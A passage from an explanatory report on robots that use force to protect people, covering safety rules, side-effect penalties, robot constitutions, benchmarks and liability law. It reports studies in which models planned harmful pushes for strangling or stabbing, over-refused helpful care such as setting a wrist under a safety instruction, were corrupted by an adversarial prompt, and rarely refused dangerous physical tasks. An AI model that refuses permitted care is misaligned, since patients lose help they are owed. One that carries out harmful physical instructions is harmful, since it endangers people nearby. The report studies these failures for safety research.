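The conditions are hardest to meet for the robots that Cooney and his colleagues have in mind. A cleaning robot works around people who rarely attack anyone, so even an accurate detector would raise mostly false alarms. Requiring that the victim can't retreat makes genuine cases even rarer. Acting only on calls for help would reduce the share of false alarms, but some victims can't call out, and an attacker could call for help too.

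Cooney and his colleagues also warn that robot defenders might lead to more violence. Violent crime rose in the United States after states passed "stand-your-ground" laws, which let people use force in self-defence without first trying to retreat. The researchers suspect that unarmed robots would not have the same effect, but worry that people might be slower to flee if they expected a robot to help, and that robots might mainly protect those who can afford them. They don't expect robots to have the abilities needed to defend people soon.

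### When a safety rule also blocks help

A ban on force would rule out much ordinary care. A robot that lifts a 70 kg patient out of bed has to push up on her body with about 690 newtons, nearly five times the sustained force that the factory specification allows on the chest. Spreading the load under her back and thighs makes this tolerable. Chest compressions can't be made gentle. A rescuer has to press an adult's breastbone down by about 5 centimetres, 100 to 120 times a minute, which takes several hundred newtons and often breaks ribs. People accept this because someone whose heart has stopped will otherwise die. Ambulance crews already use machines for compressions, but a person positions the machine on the chest and decides to start it.

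Xie, Rice and Correll (2025), in *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force*, measured what can happen when a safety rule doesn't distinguish well between forceful help and assault. Following up the experiments in which a vision-language model planned pushes for a robot arm, they gave three models pictures of a person and asked for six motions. Three were meant to help: setting a dislocated wrist, massaging a neck and making the first cut in stomach surgery. The other three were breaking a wrist, strangling a neck and stabbing a man.

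They made 1,800 requests in all, asking for each motion with and without an added safety instruction. The instruction included Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot from injuring a person or letting one come to harm through inaction. It also told the model to stop and plan no force if it might be violating the law. The table shows the share of requests for which each model planned a push or twist above a set strength.

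| Model | Harmful, without instruction | Harmful, with instruction | Helpful, without instruction | Helpful, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20% | 0% | 31% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 55% | 32% | 44% | 25% |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 84% | 27% | 75% | 72% |
| Average | 53% | 19% | 50% | 38% |

The models' built-in safeguards often failed. The instruction prevented many, but not all, of the harmful plans, along with about a quarter of the helpful ones. The rate of helpful plans fell from 49 to 30 per cent for the surgical cut and from 67 to 53 per cent for the wrist, but stayed at 33 per cent for the massage. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average planned force for the helpful tasks roughly doubled under the instruction.

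A second test used 360 requests about how hard a robot should grip a wrist or neck. The instruction cut harmful grips from 67 per cent of requests to 1.7 per cent, but it also cut helpful ones from 91 to 45 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped helping entirely, even though two of the four helpful tasks needed only a light touch to check a swollen wrist or neck for fractures.

Asimov's law forbids harmful inaction as well as injury, so in principle a model could break it by refusing to set a broken wrist. But the only action the instruction gave for a possible violation was to stop. This treated inaction as safe and gave a cautious model good reason to refuse.

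The safety instruction looks worthwhile if people ask for harmful and helpful motions equally often, because on average it prevented almost three harmful plans for every helpful one it blocked. In a care home, harmful requests should be rare. If they made up 1 request in 1,000, the instruction would, at the same rates, block about 350 helpful plans for every harmful one it prevented. It might still be worth having, because a strangling is much worse than a missed massage, but the lost help would be a large part of its effect.

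This study can't show how much good care was lost, because a plan counted as helpful if its force was high enough or, in the grip test, if it used any force at all. No robot touched anyone, and some of the blocked plans might have injured the patient. The models date from early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

GPT 4.1 Mini's results suggest that safeguards don't always prevent this much help. In the grip test, it kept all its helpful grips and lost almost all its harmful ones. Xie and colleagues think robots should be developed with safeguards, but they call for research on ways to prevent harm that interfere less with help. They give night-time care of old people as an example of work that needs both help and protection from harm.

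A total ban on force makes more sense for a patrol robot than for a care robot. A patient who asks a robot to lift her has consented and can tell it to stop, and leaving her on the floor may be more dangerous than lifting her. A stranger in a shopping centre hasn't agreed to be grabbed, and most of the alarms that would lead a patrol robot to grab him would be false.

### What cars that brake by themselves can teach

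Automatic emergency braking is the best-measured case of a machine that acts physically to prevent harm without waiting for permission. It brakes when it detects something ahead and the driver doesn't brake. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) combines data on 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 American states. Cars with the system ran into the vehicle in front 49.1 per cent less often than cars without it. The reduction was 55.3 per cent for crashes with at least a moderate injury and 41.8 per cent for those with a serious or fatal one.

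PARTS is a partnership between carmakers and NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator. According to NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*, an independent non-profit does the analysis, but all the members have to agree on what to study. A carmaker could therefore in principle block a question it disliked.

The data don't include how far each car was driven, so PARTS uses crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind as a measure of how much it was on the road. The calculation, before adjustments for things like weather and the driver's age, is:

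reduction = 1 − (striking / struck, cars with braking) / (striking / struck, cars without braking)

This works only if automatic braking doesn't change how often a car gets hit from behind. It might, because a car that brakes suddenly gives the driver behind less time to react. One early analysis of American crashes found that vehicles with a collision warning and automatic braking were hit from behind 20 per cent more often, but vehicles whose automatic braking worked only at low speeds were hit 12 per cent less often.

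If the 20 per cent increase applied to the cars in the PARTS data, the true reduction in running into other vehicles would be about 39 per cent instead of 49. For every 100 crashes in which an ordinary car hit another vehicle and 100 in which it was hit, a car with automatic braking would have 61 and 120. The total would fall from 200 to 181, a much smaller improvement, and some of the harm would have moved to other people. PARTS defends its method by citing a comparison with actual mileage, which supported it.

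False braking is harder to measure. If a car brakes hard for a shadow and nothing hits it, there is no crash for police to report. But if another car hits it, the crash counts as evidence that the car was on the road a lot, which makes automatic braking look better than it is. PARTS also has no record of whether the system was switched on or activated in a given crash.

Automatic braking has helped people outside cars much less. With systems designed to detect pedestrians, cyclists and other people not in motor vehicles, crashes in which the front of a car hit them fell by only 8.5 per cent. In tests described in *The crash reduction potential of automatic emergency braking systems*, two systems slowed the car for cyclists by day but barely slowed it when it came up behind a cyclist at night with its headlights dipped. Unusual situations are difficult too. Rear-end crashes involving a car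 with automatic braking are more likely than those involving a car without it to have features such as an icy road or a vehicle ahead that is turning.

The results show that a machine can prevent a great deal of harm by acting on its own prediction faster than a person could approve it. They also show why researchers need to count injuries to everyone involved, including the people in the car behind. But we can't assume that using force against a person would bring as much benefit, because braking reduces the energy of a collision, whereas a push adds energy. Tackling someone by mistake also hurts them, while braking by mistake usually delays a car by only a few seconds. And a person, unlike the vehicle ahead, may resist, pretend to be in danger or call friends. If anything, braking supports a cautious version of the no-force rule, in which a robot first responds to danger by reducing the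 force of its own movements.

### What people say they would accept

Seassau, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked people what a delivery robot should do when it witnesses violence. They gave one online questionnaire to 80 participants about whether the robot should intervene, and another to 100 about how. The situations included verbal and physical violence by civilians and police, and the robots were either humanoid or wheeled. Participants agreed more with intervention by a human than by a robot, even though they often rated the robot as more effective. Filming was one of the strategies they preferred. It involves no force and may be suitable when the violent person is a police officer.

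Cooney and his colleagues showed people in Japan and the United States eight short animations in which a defender stops an attack, and asked them to rate how acceptable the defender's actions were on a scale from 1 to 7. After discarding invalid answers, they had 299 participants in Japan and 249 in the United States. In both countries, people were most willing to accept a robot that used non-lethal force against a lethal attack, and least willing to accept a driverless car as the defender or a robot that used lethal force. Only the Japanese rating of the driverless car averaged below neutral.

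Japanese participants preferred a human defender to a robot, while Americans had no significant preference. Americans were also more willing to accept lethal force by a robot. Nationality may not explain all of these differences, because 69 per cent of the American participants were men, compared with 48 per cent of the Japanese, and the Americans were six years younger on average. The researchers also discarded the answers of 58 Americans but only 5 Japanese.

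High approval in such a survey isn't evidence that a robot would do more good than harm. The animations made it obvious who the attacker was, and the defender always succeeded. Participants never saw a robot pull a rescuer off an attacker, or break a victim's arm while trying to help. A real robot has to act before it knows whether its force will work. Someone who approves of the robot in the animation might not approve of one that grabs many innocent people for every attacker.

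Public opinion also matters because voters can refuse to allow robots that use force on people, and people who object to such a robot may fight it or free the person it is holding. A survey could help predict these reactions if it also showed people cases of false alarms, failed rescues and robots that did not intervene.

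## Can robots be built to foresee and limit side effects?

If the public accepts some robots that use force on people, engineers will want to limit the damage. They could make a robot predict the side effects of each action and count them against that action. They could also use simpler measures, such as making the robot warn people first, or they could give it written rules.

### Penalties for side effects

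A robot that learns from rewards has no reason to protect anything its reward leaves out. If designers reward it only for crossing a room quickly, it may knock over a vase on the way. They could add a penalty for breaking vases, but they could never list everything worth protecting.

A side-effect penalty is meant to work without such a list. The robot compares what it could still achieve after an action with what it could have achieved after doing nothing, which is the inaction baseline. A bigger difference means a lower score:

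score = task reward − λ × penalty

The number λ (lambda) sets how heavily side effects count. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) mentions two well-known penalties for side effects.

Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability in 2018. For every possible situation *s*, the robot estimates how easily it could still bring that situation about:

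penalty = average over all *s* of max(0, R₀(*s*) − R₁(*s*))

Here R₀ is how reachable the situation is after inaction, and R₁ is how reachable it is after the action. Both are 0 for a situation the robot can never reach and 1 for one that already exists, and they shrink as the robot needs more steps to reach it. The formula counts negative values of R₀ − R₁ as zero, so the robot loses points for destroying options but gains none for creating them.

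Attainable utility preservation, which Turner and colleagues published in 2020, uses a set of extra goals instead of every possible situation:

penalty = sum over all goals *i* of |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(inaction)|

Qᵢ measures how well the robot could do at goal *i* from then on. Turner and colleagues also rescale the sum. The vertical bars mean that a gain is penalized as much as a loss, partly to discourage an agent from making itself more powerful than its task requires.

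Both penalties are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers tried them on simulated agents in small grid worlds, and Turner and others later moved on to a larger simulated game. There is little sign that anyone has tried either on a robot strong enough to push a person. One obstacle is the number of situations to consider. A room with 20 objects, each in any of 10 places, has 10²⁰ possible arrangements, so a robot could only estimate the average.

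### A falling shelf

Suppose a shelf is about to fall on a man, and a robot beside him can push him clear or stand still. The designers have listed 10 things somebody might want to happen later that day, such as the man walking home or a colleague using the laptop on his desk.

If the robot stands still, the shelf injures the man and only 4 of the 10 remain possible. If it pushes him, he is unhurt and the other 6 remain possible too, but he knocks the laptop to the floor as he stumbles, which rules out one of the original 4. Counting one point for each option, the two kinds of penalty come out like this:

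| | Stand still | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Options still open | 4 | 9 |
| Options gained compared with inaction | 0 | 6 |
| Options lost compared with inaction | 0 | 1 |
| Penalty on any change | 0 | 7 |
| Penalty on lost options only | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the robot also gets 5 points for preventing an injury, and λ is 1. The penalty on any change counts the man's escape as a side effect, so the push scores 5 − 7 = −2, and the robot stands still and lets the shelf hit him. Under the penalty on lost options, the push scores 5 − 1 = 4 and the robot saves him. Designers could make the first penalty allow the rescue by setting λ below about 0.7, but this would also weaken the penalty for other side effects.

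Neither penalty gives the robot a reason to save anyone. If its only task is sweeping the floor and it earns no reward for preventing injuries, the push scores −7 under one penalty and −1 under the other, while standing still scores 0 under both.

That would change if the baseline were the moment before the shelf came loose, when all 10 options were open. The robot would then lose 6 points for standing still and only 1 for pushing. But it would also lose points whenever anyone else used something up, so it might try to stop a colleague from eating the last sandwich.

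A less obvious weakness of the penalty on lost options is that a false alarm can make it omit the harm it is supposed to prevent. The robot calculates the penalty from its own prediction of what would happen if it did nothing. Suppose the shelf is secure, but the robot expects it to injure the man and pushes him, and he hits his head. The push destroys 7 options, the 6 that depended on his health and the one that depended on the laptop. Even if the robot had foreseen the head injury, it would have counted only the laptop option, because it expected the shelf to injure him anyway.

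### Counting what people can do

Heitzig and Potham object that both penalties measure what the agent could still do rather than what people could. If a cleaning robot's list of goals leaves out people's health, an injured man might hardly affect its options.

They propose that a robot should try to preserve and increase human power, which they define as a person's ability to reach many possible goals. For each goal, the robot estimates a number *C* between 0 and 1, roughly the chance that the person will reach the goal, reduced if it takes a long time. It then combines these numbers:

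power = log₂(sum of *C*² over all goals)

Squaring the probabilities makes reliable options count for more. One goal that somebody can certainly reach adds 1 to the sum, while two goals with a 50 per cent chance each add only 0.5 together. In the shelf example, assume that all 10 options are goals the man has, and that each is either certain or impossible. He then has log₂ 4 = 2 units of power if the robot stands still and log₂ 9, or about 3.2, if it pushes, so this robot would save him without any special reward for rescues.

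When several people are involved, the formula gives more weight to those with less power. Heitzig and Potham also require that, for some losses to one person, no gain to an equally powerful person can make up for them. This could stop a robot from crushing one person to give another a small advantage.

The proposal is theoretical so far, with practical testing left to a companion paper. It could also lead a robot to use more force than a side-effect penalty would. A fall would take away almost all the options of the climber on the ledge, while pulling him back would take away only the climb, so the robot might drag him away from a risk he had chosen to take.

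### Speaking and blocking first

A designer could avoid most of this calculation by making the robot try the gentlest and most reversible step first. It would speak, then stand in the way, and touch the person only if both failed.

This could work well at the hole. If the woman is 10 seconds from the edge, a warning might take 2 seconds to say and she might take another 1.5 seconds to respond, which leaves more than 6 seconds for the robot to move in front of her. It can't work for a shelf that drops straight off a wall, because an object falls two metres in about 0.6 seconds. The shelf would hit the man before he could react to a shout.

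A robot that uses up its time on warnings may also have to use more force than one that moves in early. Stopping a walking adult in a quarter of a second instead of half a second doubles the average force to about 400 newtons.

The gentle steps can also cause harm. A sudden shout could make someone on a ladder turn round and fall, and the delivery robot that hurt the wheelchair user had only stopped in front of him.

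The designer therefore has to let the robot skip steps in an emergency, perhaps whenever it predicts an injury within two seconds. But then a false alarm about a fast-developing danger leads the robot directly to force. The sequence protects best against false alarms about slower dangers, because the person has time to answer that nothing is wrong.

### Margins and commitment

Because of the optimizer's curse, a robot should also use force only when the predicted advantage is more than slight. The Nao robot that blocked a person's way had a simple threshold of this sort.

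The table shows what a margin would do in the earlier example, where a robot compares 30 interventions that are each one unit worse than standing still and its estimates have a typical error of one unit. The last column shows how often a robot with the same error would miss a rescue that was really two units better than standing still, if that rescue was the only intervention available.

| Required margin | Chance of needless force | Chance of missing the rescue |
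|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.4% | 2% |
| 1 | 50% | 16% |
| 2 | 4% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 84% |

No margin in the table makes both risks small. Better estimates help much more than changing the margin. If the typical error were half a unit, a margin of 1 would reduce needless force to 0.1 per cent and missed rescues to 2 per cent.

The margin should apply only to starting or increasing force. If a robot needed strong evidence before letting go, it would keep holding people after its reason for holding them had become doubtful.

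Committing to a choice addresses the opposite problem, the dithering that Winfield blamed for his robot's failed rescues. A robot could keep each choice for, say, two seconds, but a person walking at normal speed covers 2.8 metres in that time. The man under the shelf might step back by himself, and a robot still committed to its push could shove him into the place where the shelf will land.

A less rigid rule would commit the robot to helping one person but let it keep updating its movements. The robot would switch to someone else only if their need were clearly greater, and it would check the scene again just before making contact. This should reduce dithering, but the robot might still be slow to respond when a child runs into greater danger behind it.

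### Asking a person

A robot could also ask someone for permission before it touches anybody. That person might recognize a game of airsoft or a play fight that the robot had mistaken for real violence.

The problem with asking an operator is the delay. If the operator takes five seconds to connect, about as long as Cruise's remote staff did, and another five to look and decide, the woman at the hole will have walked 14 metres. When the shelf is falling, the robot has no time to ask.

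Too many requests can also make an operator careless. If one person handled requests from 100 robots like the one patrolling the shopping centre, each with about 20 false alarms a day, she would get a request about every 21 seconds over a 12-hour day, and only about 1 in 100 would be genuine. She might start refusing requests without checking them, or approving them unchecked if she trusted the robots too much. Even trained people can accept a false warning, as the Patriot crew did.

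The designer must also decide what the robot does when nobody answers its request for confirmation. Someone can die if the robot waits after losing its connection, but if it goes ahead without an answer, the request has only delayed its own decision. Human confirmation is therefore more useful for slower decisions, such as whether to keep holding a man who has stopped struggling or whether to move after a collision.

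### Written rules for robots

Language models let people give a robot rules in plain English. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind call a list of such rules a constitution in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). They put the constitution at the start of the model's prompt, then asked the model whether a proposed action would break any of the rules.

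The researchers generated many of the rules from pictures instead of writing them all themselves. They started with ordinary photographs from robots and people wearing cameras. A model proposed a change that would make the scene more dangerous, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator made the new picture. The model then wrote good and bad instructions for that scene, along with rules that would prevent the bad ones. To improve a rule, the model generated a case where the rule would go wrong and wrote an amendment, sometimes repeating this up to 10 times.

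Sermanet and colleagues tested the rules on the ASIMOV benchmark, a collection of questions about pictured scenes, described injuries and moral dilemmas. The score is the share of the model's judgements that matched those of human raters. In an "adversary" version of the test, the prompt told the model to treat good as bad but still to obey its constitution. These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro:

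| Rules given to the model | Normal test | Adversary test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Isaac Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| 128 generated rules, amended 10 times | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The paper's best overall score, 84.3 per cent, is the average of the two figures in the bottom row. In the normal test, the longest rules improved the score by only 4 percentage points, and even this may overstate their benefit, because the model without rules had to judge whether an action was desirable, a vaguer question than whether it broke a given rule. The single rule "Do no harm" scored 86.3 per cent, so most of the good judgement seems to come from the model. Detailed rules helped far more when something had corrupted the model's values. But 128 amended rules came to about 300,000 characters, which is slow for a robot to process and too long for most people to check.

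The rules could also hinder a rescue. One generated constitution tells the robot to obtain consent before any action, which would forbid pushing the man away from the shelf. But its first rule prioritizes human safety, so the robot would have to decide which rule to follow. In a live demonstration, a model refused to let someone cut a banana because its constitution protected fragile items.

Amendments can loosen or tighten a rule on force. Asimov's First Law might stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, because surgery injures the patient. The amending process changed the law so that the robot should minimize harm instead. *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) describes the same kind of process starting with a rule that let robots use violence in immediate self-defence. After five amendments, the rule forbade self-defence that carried any risk of harm to a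 human. If a similar rule covered defending other people, a robot could hardly ever restrain an attacker.

For that second benchmark, a model recalled decisions by robots and other machines in 824 works, mostly science fiction, and invented alternatives. The main test used 51 questions and 264 possible answers, which three people labelled. On the 189 answers where all three agreed, the model matched them 79.4 per cent of the time without a constitution and 95.8 per cent with the best one, an amended version of Asimov's Three Laws. That version scored only 45 per cent in the adversary test. The fictional machines' original decisions matched the raters' views 21.2 per cent of the time.

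These scores probably overstate how well a model would handle hard cases, because the headline figures exclude the answers raters disagreed on, which are the most difficult ones. Many of the stories were also already in the model's training data.

Both benchmarks test judgements about described or pictured scenes, not what happens after a robot acts. A model could correctly approve pushing the man clear of the shelf, and the robot could still push him into a table.

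A constitution might be more useful as a separate check on the robot's commands. In the first paper, Sermanet and colleagues gave a second model seven dangerous driving commands like those a tricked robot might produce. It rejected all seven with some constitutions and five with an extended version of Asimov's laws. But it also rejected all seven without any constitution when its prompt told it to reason step by step and ignore claims that the scene was only a game or simulation. A separate check may therefore matter more than the exact rules. The test assumed that nobody had tampered with the second model, and the researchers' fuller safety system was only a design.

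### From judgements to robots that move

Jindal and colleagues later tested whether models could apply rules about a robot's physical limits. They gave the models 164 pictures, each with a rule such as a maximum weight the robot could lift, and asked them to point to objects the robot could safely handle. Even the best model pointed to a forbidden object in 38.6 per cent of cases, and the worst did so in 75 per cent. A robot that can't apply a simple rule about its gripper may also misapply a rule about how hard it can safely push somebody.

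Training on 200 examples of such rules helped a Google robotics model break fewer of them than any of the leading models tested. The model learned to list every object in the picture and check each one, and its reasoning became about half as long.

In July 2026 Google released a successor, ASIMOV-Agentic. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, it tests whether a model in charge of a robot refuses tasks that break its limits, stops the robot when a person is too close or a part fails, blocks tasks the robot probably can't do, and asks a human when it is uncertain. All of these responses make a robot do less, so a good score would not show that the robot could carry out a rescue.

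*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google's newest robot-planning model also halts a humanoid as a precaution when someone is nearby and restarts it only once the area is clear. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) calls this a key requirement of the safety standards for robots that work beside people. But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that the company's models' ability to stop for people is not a guaranteed safety-rated system, and *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026) prohibits using the model for safety-critical work, including in healthcare and transport.

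The model's timing is one reason for caution. Hansen and Xu report that when the model had to find a critical moment in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, it was off by an average of 0.96 seconds, which is longer than an object takes to fall two metres.

The clearest recent test of language models on a physical robot gave less reassuring results than many question-and-answer tests. *Inspect Robots* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, by having each control a two-armed robot and giving it four unsafe instructions, 20 times each. Four of the models mostly refused to mutilate a human-shaped object. No model refused any of the other three tasks more than once in 20 attempts, although some of those tasks could have caused serious harm, such as a fire with people in the room.

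In the picture-based tests by Cui and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 rarely told a robot to go ahead when it should have been more careful. The tasks were different, and a model that accepts a dangerous task may still take precautions, but the contrast is a good reason not to treat correct answers about pictures as evidence of safe behaviour. The same models are also getting better at physical work. Astra scored 33 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on a separate set of ordinary tasks, so a model that accepts a harmful instruction is more likely to carry it out successfully.

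Tests in simulated homes have found similar problems. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes a test with 450 hazardous tasks, in which models rejected only 5 to 10 per cent of the dangerous instructions. In another, even models that perceived scenes well almost never refused such instructions. In a third, which measured whether models took precautions in the right order, prompting them to reason about safety made them safer but less likely to finish the job.

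### Dummies and simulated people

Engineers can test a robot's push on a dummy before the robot pushes a real person. Sensors in the dummy can measure the force and pressure and record which part of the body the robot hits, and engineers can repeat the same push thousands of times. If none of 3,000 pushes exceeds a force limit, they can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 would exceed it under the same conditions.

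A dummy can't react as a person would. It can't step to regain its balance, so it may fall where a healthy adult would stay upright. It can't twist away, grab the robot's arm or call for a friend. Tests with dummies therefore give much better evidence about the first moment of contact than about any struggle that follows.

Simulation lets engineers study rare or dangerous events, including ones with crowds and children. But simulated people behave according to the programmers' assumptions or data. Suppose a robot's hold injures 1 per cent of people who stay still and 20 per cent of those who struggle. If the programmers assume that 1 person in 10 struggles, the simulated injury rate is 2.9 per cent. If 3 in 10 actually struggle, the true rate is 6.7 per cent. Running the simulation a million more times would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

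Some testers also need to try to deceive the robot. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, argues that tests must move from text into physical space, where an attacker could mislead a robot with a specially designed sticker or a forged voice command. A robot that had learned to stop whenever someone said "I'm fine" might release a victim if an attacker played a recording of those words.

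Virtual reality lets researchers observe how real people react to a simulated scene, as in McClurg's school-shooting experiment. They can see whether people hesitate, dodge or turn towards a robot. However, the participants know that the robot can't hurt them, and a virtual shove exerts no force on them.

Volunteers could face a real, padded robot that only speaks or blocks their way but, unlike the man under the shelf, they would expect it to do something. To study surprise, researchers could observe how passers-by respond when robots warn them or stand in front of a marked hazard, without letting the robots touch anyone. They could then count how often people ignored, pushed or walked round the robot, and correct the simulation before testing any robot that grabs.

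## Who answers for the harm, and which rules apply?

A robot that has passed every test can still break someone's wrist. The injured person may want compensation, and a court may have to decide whether the force was lawful. Judges and lawmakers developed the rules on force for human conduct, and several depend on what a person believed or feared.

### Necessity, proportionality and reasonable belief

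Police may generally use force only when it is necessary, meaning that gentler methods have failed or have no prospect of working. The force must also be proportionate, so an officer may not shoot a man to stop him stealing a bicycle. The United Nations' 1990 Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials contain both requirements.

American courts ask whether a police officer's use of force was objectively reasonable. Under the Supreme Court's Graham v. Connor (1989), which *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) quotes, judges must take the perspective of "a reasonable officer on the scene", without the benefit of hindsight. An officer who mistakes a phone for a gun can therefore act lawfully if the mistake was reasonable.

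A teleoperated robot fits these tests fairly well, because an officer still makes the decision. After the Dallas killing, the ACLU, an American civil liberties group, said it generally makes no legal difference whether police kill with a remote-controlled robot or a firearm. A grand jury found the killing justified, according to Governing's *The Rising Call for Regulating Police Robots*.

An autonomous robot's use of force is harder to judge than an officer's. Whether force is necessary depends on the alternatives, and a robot can wait without risking a life, so it may not need force where an officer would. *Regulating Police Robots* (Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, 2023) concludes that robots should face much stricter standards than officers. It proposes extending most limits on police to robots, but not the powers officers have because their work is dangerous. For example, an officer may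 pat down a suspect to protect herself from a hidden weapon, but a robot doesn't need that protection.

Judging proportionality requires comparing different kinds of harm. The consequence engine's designers scored a collision as 4 and a fall as 10, but a court has no official scale to check those numbers against.

The test of reasonable belief is the hardest to apply to robots. Courts forgive some mistakes because officers make split-second decisions under stress. Joh (2016), in *Policing Police Robots*, points out that a robot feels no fear or anger, and asks whether the law should excuse fewer of its mistakes. It is also unclear whether a court should compare the robot with a careful officer, similar robots or a robot built by a careful engineer.

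*The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* suggests getting round part of this problem by asking whether police acted reasonably in using an algorithm at all. A court can ask a police chief why she sent a robot into a crowded station, even though it can't establish the robot's state of mind. A 2025 Supreme Court ruling may help. According to Policing Project's *Recent Announcements*, the Court unanimously rejected the "moment-of-the-threat doctrine", which some courts had used to consider only the instant when an officer felt threatened. The case involved a human officer, but looking beyond that instant could also lead a court to examine how police tested and deployed a robot.

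If someone attacks only the robot, the usual justification for police force largely disappears. Isaacs and colleagues argue that shooting at a robot hardly justifies force in return. Joh is less certain, because courts might not treat robots purely as property. She suggests that a robot might be allowed some non-lethal force to prevent its own destruction. But if Zhu and colleagues are right that frightened people may legally hit a robot, a robot that defends itself could injure someone who has broken no law.

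### Asaro's argument against automating police force

Most robot designers try to keep their machines from hurting people, but the designer of an armed police robot has to specify when it should hurt them. Asaro (2016), in *Hands up, Don’t Shoot!*, calls this the "deadly design problem". He accepts that engineers might build a robot that recognizes raised hands as surrender, but thinks other parts of the legal guidelines would be much harder to implement.

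Even raised hands can be ambiguous. Bystanders in the Amsterdam footage raised their palms to calm others. A man who ignores a shouted order may be deaf, and a man holding a hammer may be a roofer. To decide whether the man with the hammer is a threat, the robot has to judge what he intends to do with it.

Asaro therefore asks researchers to stop designing robots that use violent or lethal force against people, and to consider ethical codes and laws against such robots. In Stanford CIS's *A New York Lawmaker Wants to Ban Police Use of Armed Robots*, he adds that police nearly always justify lethal force as self-defence, while "a robot has no right to self-defense". He also worries that a rare success with an armed robot could lead police to use them much more widely. American police created SWAT teams, their heavily armed units, for emergencies such as bank robberies, but now use them mostly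 to serve drug warrants.

The philosopher Ryan Jenkins, interviewed in Marketplace's *Real-world RoboCop*, gives the partial answer that police may need to protect a hostage, and that a robot doesn't need a right to self-defense to defend someone else.

A stronger reply is that a robot doesn't have to apply the whole law of force. Designers could allow it to use force only in a few situations that are relatively easy to verify, such as one person repeatedly stabbing another. The robot would miss many cases where force was justified, but the law mostly limits how much force police may use and rarely requires them to use it.

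Supporters of robot police can also argue that a robot wouldn't shoot out of fear. Reason (2020) cites the 2016 traffic stop in which a police officer shot and killed Philando Castile. A robot approaching his car would not have fired unless someone had programmed it to. But Reason rejects the broader case for robot police because that case assumes flawless ethics and programming.

The reply is strongest for a robot that blocks a person or holds an arm, because the robot can let go if it is wrong. The reply is much weaker for firearms and stun guns, because the robot can't undo a shot. Asaro's moratorium therefore seems justified for weapons, but could be too broad if "violent force" includes every firm grip.

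### Who pays when an intervention injures someone

Suppose a shopping centre owns the robot at the hole, a security firm operates it, and separate companies made the machine and its software. If it injures the woman, who pays depends largely on what went wrong.

| What went wrong | Example | Who would probably be liable |
|---|---|---|
| A defect | Faulty software doubles the robot's speed | The maker, and the software supplier if its code was at fault |
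| A foreseeable misuse | The security firm uses the robot in crowds, against the manual | The security firm, and perhaps the maker if it could easily have prevented this |
| A reasonable choice that turned out badly | The hole was open and the robot hit her gently, but she broke her wrist | Possibly nobody |

The shopping centre could also be liable as the owner if it skipped maintenance, ignored a safety update or put the robot in an unsuitable place. The details vary by country, and several companies can share the cost.

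The last row shows a gap in the law. A negligence claim requires someone to have been careless, and a product liability claim usually requires a defect. If the robot made the best available choice and its makers were careful, the woman with the broken wrist may have neither claim. Her lawyer would probably argue that thicker padding would have prevented the injury, and a court might then treat the thin padding as a defect. A human rescuer could usually argue that she would have consented in an emergency, but it is unclear whether a company could argue the same on behalf of its robot.

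Isaacs and colleagues reach similar conclusions about police robots. They say police should be liable if they deliberately use a robot to hurt someone unlawfully, and so should the maker if it could have foreseen such misuse and failed to add a lock. If a robot malfunctions, courts could start by presuming that the maker was at fault, unless the victim was careless. Police might still share the blame if they put the robot somewhere dangerous. Their example is the New York police's patrol robot, which weighed nearly 400 pounds and worked in a busy subway station with narrow platforms.

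If a police robot catches a robber but injures bystanders, Isaacs and colleagues suggest that both the maker and the police should perhaps pay. They would make police more liable as robots become more autonomous, to encourage close supervision. This makes sense when an officer has time to intervene, but if the robot has only half a second to act, extra liability can't improve supervision. It might still persuade police not to use the robot in such situations.

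Qualified immunity is another obstacle for victims of police robots in the United States. It protects officials from being sued for damages unless they violated a "clearly established" right, which in practice often requires an earlier case with nearly identical facts. Isaacs and colleagues describe a 2018 appeal decision, Baxter v. Bracey, about a man bitten by a police dog while he sat with his arms raised. An earlier case had established that police may not release a dog on a suspect who is lying down, but the court decided that case wasn't similar enough, and the man lost. Almost any injury by a police robot would be new in some way, so victims may have to sue the robot's maker instead.

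Isaacs and colleagues propose a compensation fund, modelled on the American programme that pays people injured by vaccines without requiring them to prove fault. Makers and buyers of police robots would pay a tax that varied with each product's safety features and past claims. The fund could pay for the broken wrist even if nobody did anything wrong. The tax would also encourage makers to prevent harm, if regulators could estimate the risk of each robot.

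Most disputes probably never produce a public ruling. The family of the girl whom a robot kicked in Xiangyang, for example, could have sought compensation under China's Civil Code, in force since 2021. The code requires venues to take reasonable steps to keep visitors safe, makes employers liable for harm their staff cause at work, and lets victims of a defective product claim from its maker or seller. The family settled instead, so no court decided how to divide the blame. The reported settlement after the Cruise crash also left the legal questions undecided.

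### European and international rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive should make it easier to claim compensation for harm caused by a defective product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The directive counts software as a product, so a software supplier can be liable even if another company built the robot. Victims don't have to prove carelessness, but they must normally prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their injury. A court can presume either point if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely.

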